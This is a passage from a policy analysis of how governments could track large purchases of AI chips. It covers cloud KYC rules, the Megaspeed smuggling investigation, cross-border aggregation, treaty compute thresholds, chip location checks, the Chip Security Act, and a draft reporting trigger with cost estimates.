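The N × T problem also arises when a customer uses several clouds. If the reporting threshold is 5,000 H100s and a developer rents 3,000 from each of three providers, each provider sees only 3,000 of the 9,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to find such customers, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. They ask the government to publish guidance on this. Having each provider report to the government instead would avoid most of that difficulty, because an official would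 add up the rentals and no provider would learn about a rival's customers.

Such a scheme would also need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the cash reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

The US government proposed part of this in January 2024, when BIS published a draft rule that would have required US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have collected details such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. They would also have reported to the Commerce Department when they knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

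BIS's draft rule covered resellers, so a customer couldn't avoid identification by renting through another company. But each provider would have reported only its own transactions, and the draft didn't cover US customers. BIS does not seem to have made it final. The training reports relied on the 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The identity checks are based on a separate order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so a later rule could still require them.

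KYC checks have since entered US rules through export controls instead. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance advising exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. That is enough power for about 7,800 H100s, not counting cooling, based on the server power figure in the first section. Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register text. The November 2026 rule goes furthest by requiring exporters to obtain a foreign data center's KYC information before shipping.

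These checks are meant to find restricted customers, so an American developer that rents 50,000 H100s from an American cloud would not appear in any of them. But Egan and Heim also wanted their scheme to support domestic safety rules.

### Megaspeed: large purchases through an intermediary

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how customs records can be used to add up one buyer's purchases. It emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it has since acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion. The count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's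 *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought nearly $2 billion of these chips soon after it opened. Most came from the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying the Chinese military, according to trade records in a New York Times report reprinted in World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* names the seller as Aivres Systems of California and says Megaspeed did not buy the hardware directly from Nvidia.

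US authorities suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China, in breach of export controls, but they have not announced charges. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement from November 2026, in which the Commerce and Justice departments confirm only the course of the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the case as a criminal investigation.

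Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. It says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. Nvidia says it accounted for all the chips at Megaspeed's sites. Thairath reports that Bloomberg also found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, but did find discrepancies between the number of chips imported and the data centers available to run them.

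Investigations also continue in Asia. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive made false statements when buying servers, but they gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. Malaysia let Speedmatrix import AI chips without a permit. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export advanced US chips, and it says it never gave Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Officials are now checking whether any of the chips left the country.

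An aggregation trigger would certainly have produced a report on purchases of this size. Even if each of the 136,000 chips was only as fast as an H100, the total is

136,000 × 15,832 ≈ 2.2 billion TPP

That is more than four times the 510 million TPP derived earlier for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The report's contents would have depended on who had to file it. Nvidia, reporting its direct customers, would have named Aivres, not Megaspeed. Aivres would have reported selling more than $1 billion of chips to Speedmatrix, so the regulator could have noticed the purchases without combining several sellers' records.

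The trigger would have been less useful for discovering Megaspeed, since Commerce was investigating by 2024 without one and journalists worked out the totals from customs data that anyone can buy. Its main benefit would have been to produce an official figure automatically, before investigators had to ask for it in May 2025.

A standing duty to report could matter if it becomes difficult for investigators to request information, because the seller has to file whether or not they ask. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* say that BIS staff had to send their requests to Nvidia through a senior official or get his approval. BIS says that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and the departments issued their joint statement partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting.

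Later deliveries are another reason for regular updates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 cut-off. At the average price of its earlier purchases, that is about 23,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer models. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that shipments to Speedmatrix continued for eight months, either through third parties or directly from Nvidia. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. Quarterly reports would have shown officials that the total was still rising, and they could then have asked who was selling.

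To check whether the chips stayed where Megaspeed said they were, an inspector needs a list of sites with the number of chips at each, which a purchase total doesn't provide. The total also would not have identified the main user. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and is its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Renting chips located outside China to a Chinese company appeared to be lawful at the time. Only Megaspeed's customer records would have shown how many of its chips Alibaba used.

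A test based on current majority ownership can miss purchases by related companies. In April 2026 Nvidia applied for a licence to sell more than 40,000 H200 chips to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company, according to a New York Times report relayed by Vedomosti's *Nvidia планировала продать чипы связанной с Megaspeed фирме* (2026). The newspaper links the buyer to Megaspeed partly through a former owner, an investment firm controlled by the sister of a former Megaspeed executive. BIS knew the quantity from the application, but the test wouldn't have added it to Megaspeed's total.

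### How many chips are diverted

Convictions give firmer evidence than the Megaspeed case, but on a smaller scale. In October 2025 a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to court documents cited in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. At Megaspeed's average price, $160 million would buy about 4,700 chips, just below the illustrative threshold of 5,000.

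In a connected case, prosecutors allege that others obtained chips through straw purchasers who falsely said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. If that is true, sellers would have recorded the straw purchasers as separate buyers, and the total for each buyer would have been even lower.

The research group C4ADS (2026) looked for diverted chips in public documents. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The Houston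 case involved more than ten times as much money as both counts combined.

Estimates that try to include unseen smuggling are far higher. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The wide range shows how much the estimate depends on their assumptions. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, but the number of cases depends on where investigators looked.

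The size of each purchase matters as much for a trigger as the overall number. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found had an average value of $268,000, enough for about nine chips each at the price the universities paid, or about 440 chips in total. A threshold of several thousand chips would have missed them even if one buyer had been behind every shipment.

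## Adding up purchases across countries

Suppose an American company has 4,000 H100-equivalents in each of the United States, Japan and Malaysia, and each country requires a report from any company with 5,000 or more. (The thresholds are invented for this example.) The company has 12,000 in all, but whether it must report them depends on which chips each country counts.

| Way of counting | Figure compared with 5,000 | Result |
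|---|---|---|
| Each country counts the chips on its territory | 4,000 in each | No reports |
| Each country counts the worldwide holdings of any company with chips there | 12,000 in each | Three reports of 12,000 |
| The countries share one count | 12,000 | One report, with a figure for each country |

A company can have more chips without a report when more countries count its purchases separately, just as it can when more unconnected sellers do. Across three countries, it can have up to 3 × 4,999 = 14,997 unreported chips.

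Under a worldwide count, a delivery in one country can trigger a report in another. If the company fills its Malaysian site first and then its Japanese one, its total reaches 5,000 with the thousandth chip in Japan, and from that day it must report to Malaysia as well as Japan. Officials who compare the three reports also need to know that each covers the same 12,000 chips, or they may add them together and get 36,000.

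One country can adopt a worldwide count without a treaty. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, came close to such a count for companies with its broadest authorisation. It required them to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and, according to Mondaq, no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The example company would have failed both tests, with 67 percent in the United States and Japan and 33 percent in Malaysia.

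### What each country can see

| Country | What its records can show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers' monthly reports on the 4,000 chips in Malaysia | The chips at home and in Japan |
| Japan | Customs declarations for the servers that enter Japan | The chips in the other two countries |
| Malaysia | Customs declarations and, under a planned law, the GPUs that data centers import | The chips in the other two countries |

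The American row has a figure for Malaysia only because Malaysia is one of five destinations with special US licence rules. US customs records don't fill the rest of the row, because server builders assemble many AI servers in Asia, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Japan doesn't pass through US customs.

### How far US export law follows a chip

US export law still applies to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States. If the example company's Malaysian subsidiary sells 1,000 chips to an Indonesian company, the sale is a re-export and needs a US licence, even though no American is involved. A sale to another company inside Malaysia is a "transfer (in-country)" and also needs a licence.

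Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so BIS also relies on its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to chips that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS kept this rule when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review, a chip covered by the foreign direct product rule remains controlled inside a foreign-made server. The de minimis rule usually exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content from US controls, but Morrison Foerster says companies can't use this exemption for the new data center control if they know of a prohibited use.

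The licence requirement under the new data center control also applies to later holders of the chips. Suppliers must tell recipients about it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data center in Johor can therefore have a duty to BIS even if it has never dealt with the agency.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put some pressure on foreign governments to help. In the November 2026 rule, BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or blacklisting of the companies involved.

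The main limit for an aggregation trigger is that these duties depend on who uses the chips and where they go. If the example company sold its Japanese chips to a German company for use in Germany, the sale would normally need no licence and BIS would receive no report. A foreign data center without restricted customers doesn't have to tell BIS how many chips it has.

Chinese chips are another gap. BIS could claim control over many of them because their makers may have used American tools or software, but a Chinese designer selling to a Chinese data center has no reason to report its orders to BIS. Epoch AI found that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, so a worldwide count based on US export records would miss much of the country's new capacity.

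Foreign law can also stop a company from answering. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The European Union's data protection law restricts similar disclosures, but only for personal data, which includes the name of a beneficial owner but not a number of chips.

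### What importing countries ask for

Malaysia has gone furthest towards its own count of GPUs, but its rule is still only planned. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the national news agency. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), published the same day, reports only that the government is considering a law. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data center bill to Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

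Malaysian officials could use the plan's disclosures to add up one company's chips across sites, although the plan isn't an aggregation trigger because it has no threshold. Three features would make the officials' totals unreliable.

Johari said in a written reply that the duty "will only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls", according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Suppose a data center has 3,000 H100s and Chinese chips with the performance of another 3,000 H100s. If Malaysia treats the Chinese chips as outside US controls, the data center declares only half of its compute.

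The declaration may also give the number of GPUs without their models. The minister hasn't specified whether operators must disclose models or serial numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. A declaration of 4,000 GPUs could mean 4,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, or about 13,600 if they are B300s.

Finally, the company that runs a data center may not own the chips in it. In a colocation data center, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary in the Megaspeed case, was such a tenant, and that BIS has since blacklisted it, Megaspeed and five other entities. An official who attributed every chip to the operator would add the tenants' chips to the wrong total.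 The ministry also plans to collect customer information, but in late November it still had no details of operators' customers in China. Securities analyst Royce Tan told The Star that this was understandable, because operators hadn't previously had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them.

The European Union already has the part of the Malaysian plan that covers power. Its energy efficiency rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year, but not their chips. That threshold is equivalent to about 390 H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, wherever the chips are. An official could use the two sets of reports to ask a developer where it trained a model, but neither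 set shows a buyer's total purchases across countries.

Singapore seems to have no standing duty to declare AI chips. It has used its fraud laws instead, and in February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with misleading server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Unlike a reporting rule, a prosecution like this requires someone to suspect wrongdoing first. China's industry ministry publishes national totals for computing power, which don't show how much any one company has.

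### Treaty proposals and their thresholds

Most proposals for an international agreement count training operations instead of chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and find that they generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10²¹ operations, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, the example company could reach them in these times:

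| Proposal | Operations | With the 4,000 H100-equivalents in one country | With all 12,000 working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 7 days | 2.4 days |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 73 days | 24 days |

The last column is a best case for the company, because distance slows communication between sites. Even without that column, each national site could pass every threshold in the table within eleven weeks, and none of the three would appear in a national report. A treaty with any of these limits would therefore need a register that covers holdings much smaller than 5,000.

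Bilge would allow development above 10²³ operations only in a joint international laboratory, and would ban it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Miotti and Wasil propose that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a less drastic treaty. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers and could order a pause.

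In November 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that counts chips. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to find every set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single set below the limit couldn't break the ban in any practical time.

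That is a stock trigger for clusters. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place or are connected by fast enough links, whoever owns them, so applying the draft's limit doesn't require deciding which companies count as one actor. The register would include all three of the example company's sites, each 250 times over the limit, but also a university department with three eight-chip servers. Such a low limit makes sense for a treaty intended to halt frontier development, but is hard to justify for a rule meant only to identify large buyers for governments.

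### Exchanging totals, exchanging names or keeping one register

Governments could share what they know in several ways, and these differ mainly in how many people learn about a particular company.

| Arrangement | What governments would have in the example | Who learns what the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of national totals | Three national totals, each including 4,000 of its chips | Nobody beyond the country concerned |
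| Exchange of named records | Three records of 4,000 under the same name | All three governments |
| Joint register | One entry of 12,000 | The register's staff and any government allowed to consult it |
| Report through the home country | One report of 12,000, with a figure for each country | The US government, which passes it to Japan and Malaysia |

National totals can't reveal a large buyer, but they let countries check their records against each other. If the United States records exports of 50,000 chips to Malaysia and Malaysia records imports of 40,000, both have a reason to look for the missing 10,000. Some differences will have innocent causes. When countries declare trade in certain chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the exporter's and importer's figures often disagree, partly because the two countries use different dates and definitions.

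To exchange named records, governments need to start keeping them at a floor below the reporting threshold. A company with a total of at least 5,000 chips across three countries must have at least 1,667 in one of them, so with a floor of 1,667, at least one government will have a record and can ask the others. The floor has to fall as more countries join, just as it does with more sellers. The governments would also have to agree on how to name companies, because a Malaysian subsidiary may share no part of its name with its American parent.

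A joint register adds up purchases once and gives every member the same total. But it is the hardest option to set up, because it needs a treaty, a staff and a budget. A single data theft could also expose the whole industry's holdings.

Tax authorities already use the arrangement in the last row. Under rules agreed through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million files a report in its parent company's country, listing its revenue, profit, tax and staff in each country where it operates. The parent's tax authority sends the report to those countries. If the parent's country doesn't take part, another country can require the report from a local subsidiary.

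This model also seems best for compute. The threshold applies to the worldwide group, the parent adds up the purchases, and governments of countries where the group has no chips learn nothing. Its weakness is that it depends on the parent's home country. If the United States didn't collect the report, Malaysia would have to demand it from a subsidiary that might have no power to obtain the parent's figures.

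### Customs records, power, satellites and inspections

Analysts have already produced one cross-border total from customs data, counting Megaspeed's 136,000 chips from Malaysian and Indonesian import records without any agreement between the two governments. Such counts depend on how precisely the importer described the goods, because international customs codes put AI servers in the same categories as other computers. They miss chips that cross a border inside a larger machine with a vague description.

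Power use gives a rough independent check. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, though neither necessarily draws that much in practice. If an official works out that the chips at a site draw 2.8 megawatts, they could be 4,000 H100s or 2,800 B200s at the rated figures. The B200s have the performance of about 6,400 H100s, so the total could be below or above the 5,000 threshold. New chips can also sit in storage for months, drawing no power.

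Power data is better for ruling out a declared number of chips. A site that draws only half a megawatt can't be running the 4,000 H100s it declares. Malaysia also plans to bill data centers for electricity they reserve but don't use, which should make the reserved amount a closer guide to what operators intend to install.

Satellite images are useful for estimating power capacity only at large sites. A 5-megawatt site can run 4,000 H100s, not counting the power used for cooling. Even if Epoch AI's method worked equally well at that size, its usual margin of error (a factor of 1.4) would give a range from 3.6 to 7 megawatts. A 5-megawatt tenant inside a bigger data center has no separate cooling plant to photograph.

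An inspector can settle what these methods only suggest, and doesn't have to examine every chip. If a fraction p of the declared chips is missing and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 400 of 4,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks a sample of 30 will find at least one missing about 96 percent of the time. If only 40 are missing, the inspector will find one 26 percent of the time with the same sample size, and would need to check roughly 300 to be 95 percent sure of finding one. These figures assume that the inspector chooses which chips to check and can verify each one's identity, which copied serial numbers would prevent.

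In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the American bill discussed below refers to "periodic" audits, when only random or short-notice visits show what a site normally contains. The objection is sound for any inspection scheme, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. But a foreign inspector needs the host country's consent to enter, so the notice period depends partly on diplomacy.

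### Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip could also report its own location. In the version that engineers discuss most, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

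If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is inconclusive, since the chip may be far away or the network may be congested.

The method is better suited to export enforcement than to counting chips by country. A 300-kilometre circle around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so a reply that places a chip in that circle doesn't show which of the three national totals the chip belongs to. The reply also doesn't identify who owns or rents the chip.

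Public evidence on how well this would work is mostly opinion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Neither statement includes an error rate, which a regulator would need before treating a failed check as proof that a chip had moved.

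The bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Accounts of its contents differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a congressional committee described it as requiring location verification, while ZDNet Korea says it doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off. The committee text that Rehman quotes supports ZDNet Korea's account. It requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, hardware or an on-site audit. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have one year after enactment to impose it.

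In mid-November 2026, lawmakers were considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate had failed. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The quoted requirement covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. For the example company, it would help verify the 8,000 chips in Japan and Malaysia but not the 4,000 in the United States. Under the bill, Commerce would also write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user. Those reports could show when chips should move from one company's total to another's.

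### Sovereignty and commercial secrecy

Governments may object to another country counting chips on their territory. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. A government that distrusts signals from an American chip could have its own officials inspect the chips instead, but then other countries would have to trust its reports.

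Malaysia's minister has offered a compromise in which US authorities can ask his government to confirm what a data center holds. This keeps the records in Malaysia, but it works only if the Americans already know which company to ask about. It is also one-sided, because the United States doesn't collect totals for chips installed at home. If Malaysia asked about the example company's other sites, Washington would have no figure for the 4,000 chips in America. A country would have a stronger case for requesting foreign totals if it collected its own.

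The US government could instead try to use its threatened penalties to get the information. That may be quicker than negotiating an exchange, but a country acting under pressure has little reason to collect more than the US wants. Malaysia's decision to leave out GPUs that are not under US controls fits this pattern, though a wish to spare operators paperwork would explain it equally well.

Companies worry that a total for each country would reveal where a developer is expanding to a host government that may own or favour a competitor. Tan suggests that Malaysia first set up a secure, confidential reporting channel, so that officials can identify the affected data centers without exposing commercially sensitive information. The tax arrangement restricts what officials may do with the reports and lets a country stop sending them to another country that breaches confidentiality. A compute exchange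 could copy both conditions and omit customers' names unless an official has a specific reason to ask for them.

Even with these protections, governments will probably refuse to report military and intelligence clusters to one another, and a cloud company that runs such a cluster might have to subtract it from its declared total. If the example company's 4,000 chips in the United States were for a classified project, Japan and Malaysia would receive a report of 8,000. That is still above the threshold, so they would know about a large buyer but would underestimate how much compute it controls.

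## A draft trigger for frontier compute, tested on five buyers

The draft below combines the choices recommended in earlier sections into one trigger for one country. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It is meant to show a regulator which companies could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Thing counted | Chips in the most tightly controlled class of the US export rules, in H100-equivalents of 15,832 TPP each |
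| Threshold | 10,000 H100-equivalents (158 million TPP), then 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and so on |
| Window | None; the total is everything the group holds, rents or has on order |
| Actor | A corporate group, meaning a parent and the companies it majority-owns or controls |
| Reporting party | The highest company in the group that the law can reach |
| Knowledge | The group must add up its own chips |
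| Recipient | One national regulator |

The group files within 15 days of reaching each level and sends short quarterly updates in between. A chip moves from "on order" to "held" on delivery, so it never counts twice. Distributors don't file for stock they are about to sell.

Sellers and cloud providers must separately record every transfer or reservation of 100 H100-equivalents or more, with the customer's name and ultimate parent. Chip designers, server builders and cloud providers send these records to the regulator every month, while smaller resellers keep theirs and hand them over if the regulator asks. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would have produced at most 200,000 records at each stage of the supply chain.

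### Why 10,000

At 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, the time that 10,000 H100s need for the run is

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 25 million seconds ≈ 290 days

That is close to the longest run a developer would sensibly plan. Epoch AI gives economic reasons to expect that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, presumably because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. Finishing in nine months would take about 10,700 H100s, so the threshold is slightly below what a buyer would need.

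The result depends on the assumed utilisation and numerical precision. At 30 percent utilisation, which Epoch AI uses in some of its estimates, the run takes 390 days. A developer that trains at 8 bits needs half as long, so 6,000 H100s could finish the run in about eight months without triggering a report. A government that expects developers to train mostly at 8 bits should set the threshold nearer 5,000.

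The draft is lenient compared with some treaty proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight, of which four specify thresholds. Three of these, listed under Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, limit processing speed. The Scher proposal would license or monitor anything above 16 H100s. The Miotti proposal would do so above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit anything above 10¹⁹, and the Aguirre proposal sets both of those limits ten times higher. At 16 bits, 10,000 H100s reach almost exactly 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the first report under the draft would be due at about the point where the Miotti proposal would impose a ban.

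### The five buyers

Each buyer below has at least 12,000 H100s, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about eight months. A perfect trigger would produce a report on all five.

**A cloud company buys 50,000 chips directly from the chip designer.** It signs a binding order on 1 March for delivery in ten monthly batches from September. The whole order counts at once, so the company passes the first three levels together and files one report by 16 March. The designer's records begin only with the September delivery. If the company filed nothing, the regulator would see 5,000 chips in September's list and a total of 10,000 by October's.

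**A developer rents 4,000 from each of three cloud providers.** It signs the contracts on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May. The third contract raises its total from 8,000 to 12,000, so its report is due by 16 May. None of the providers knows about the other two contracts, but all three send their records to the regulator, which can add up the contracts if the providers identify the customer in the same way.

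**Four companies with the same undisclosed owner buy 3,000 each.** The draft also requires a report in this case, because the owner controls all four. If the owner doesn't file one, the sellers' records show four medium-sized customers with no apparent connection.

One remedy is to make any company with 2,500 H100-equivalents declare its ultimate parent directly to the regulator. At the end of 2025, no more than about 2,300 owners outside the five largest could have reached that threshold. An owner could still lie, but the regulator would then have a signed false statement. It could also compare the declarations with ownership registers and the accounts used to pay for the chips.

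The penalty has to be large enough to matter. According to Mayer Brown (2024), a company that failed to report under the 2024 BIS proposal risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, the maximum fine is less than a third of the cost of one of the 12,000 chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests the stronger incentive of making access to the newest chips conditional on taking part in the regulatory scheme. Sellers would then stop deliveries to a group that hadn't filed.

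**A buyer gets 12,000 chips from a reseller outside the scheme.** The buyer must still report within 15 days of its order, but nobody else confirms the figure. If the chip designer takes part in the scheme, its list shows 12,000 chips going to a reseller that has no data centers, and an official can ask where they went. The remedy is to bar designers and server builders from supplying resellers unless they agree to pass on their customers' records.

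That remedy fails if the designer is also outside the scheme. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Meituan didn't name the chip maker, and outsiders haven't been able to verify the claim, but an American regulator would have no record of such a purchase.

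**Two independent firms pool 6,000 chips each for one training run.** Neither firm owns the other and each is below the threshold, so the draft requires nothing. The clause on acting together, from the section on corporate groups, would close this gap by counting buyers that agree to use their chips for the same run as one buyer from the day of the agreement. The regulator would depend on the firms to report the agreement, since the sellers' records would be the same without it.

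| Buyer | Report required? | Date it falls due | Can officials find it without the buyer's report? | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company, 50,000 | Yes | 15 days after the order | Yes, from the designer's list | None needed |
| Developer, 3 × 4,000 | Yes | 15 days after the third contract | Yes, by adding up the clouds' lists | A common company identifier |
| Four linked companies, 4 × 3,000 | Yes | 15 days after the order that takes the group to 10,000 | No | Declaration of the ultimate parent from 2,500 |
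| Customer of an outside reseller, 12,000 | Yes | 15 days after the order | Only as chips missing from a reseller's stock | Supply only resellers that pass on records |
| Two firms pooling, 2 × 6,000 | No | Never | No | Count buyers that agree on a joint run as one |

The draft therefore requires four of the five buyers to report, but if the buyers stayed silent, the sellers' and cloud providers' records would reliably reveal only two.

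### How many reports, and what they would cost

By the method from the section on units, at most 585 owners could have had 10,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and at least eight did. Counting developers that rent compute would raise both numbers. Suppose the true figure is 100 groups. If each files quarterly updates, plus one report a year because its compute has doubled, the regulator gets about 500 filings a year, or two each working day.

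The only official estimate of the burden is from BIS, which put the total for its 2024 proposal at 5,000 hours a year. BIS assessed in the Federal Register (2024) that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded its thresholds. The burden would be 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. BIS gave no cost in dollars, so the table assumes $150 an hour for the lawyers and engineers who would do the work.

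| Groups that file | Hours per group | Total hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 5,000 | $750,000 |
| 100 | 333 | 33,300 | $5 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | $15 million |
| 585 | 333 | 195,000 | $29 million |

In its comments on the proposal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), which represents technology companies, called the estimate of 333 hours far too low. It offered no estimate of its own, so its complaint is hard to assess, but even 1,000 hours would cost a group $150,000 a year, or about 0.04 percent of the price of 10,000 chips. CCIA also asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

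Reporting under the draft should also take less time than under the BIS proposal. After each notice, BIS would have sent questions about training plans, ownership of the finished model, protection against theft, and safety tests. A compute report needs only the totals, the sites and the companies in the group. CCIA also wanted companies with nothing new to report to be able to confirm this in a line or two. BIS had promised this in its explanation of the proposal, but CCIA found the wording of the rule unclear, so the draft should state it explicitly in the rule.

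Sellers' records would add a smaller cost. Covering one stage's sales of all the compute sold up to the end of 2025 would take 200,000 records. At eight minutes each, FinCEN's estimate for a cash report, that would be about 27,000 hours of work, or $4 million.

### What the regulator should do with a report

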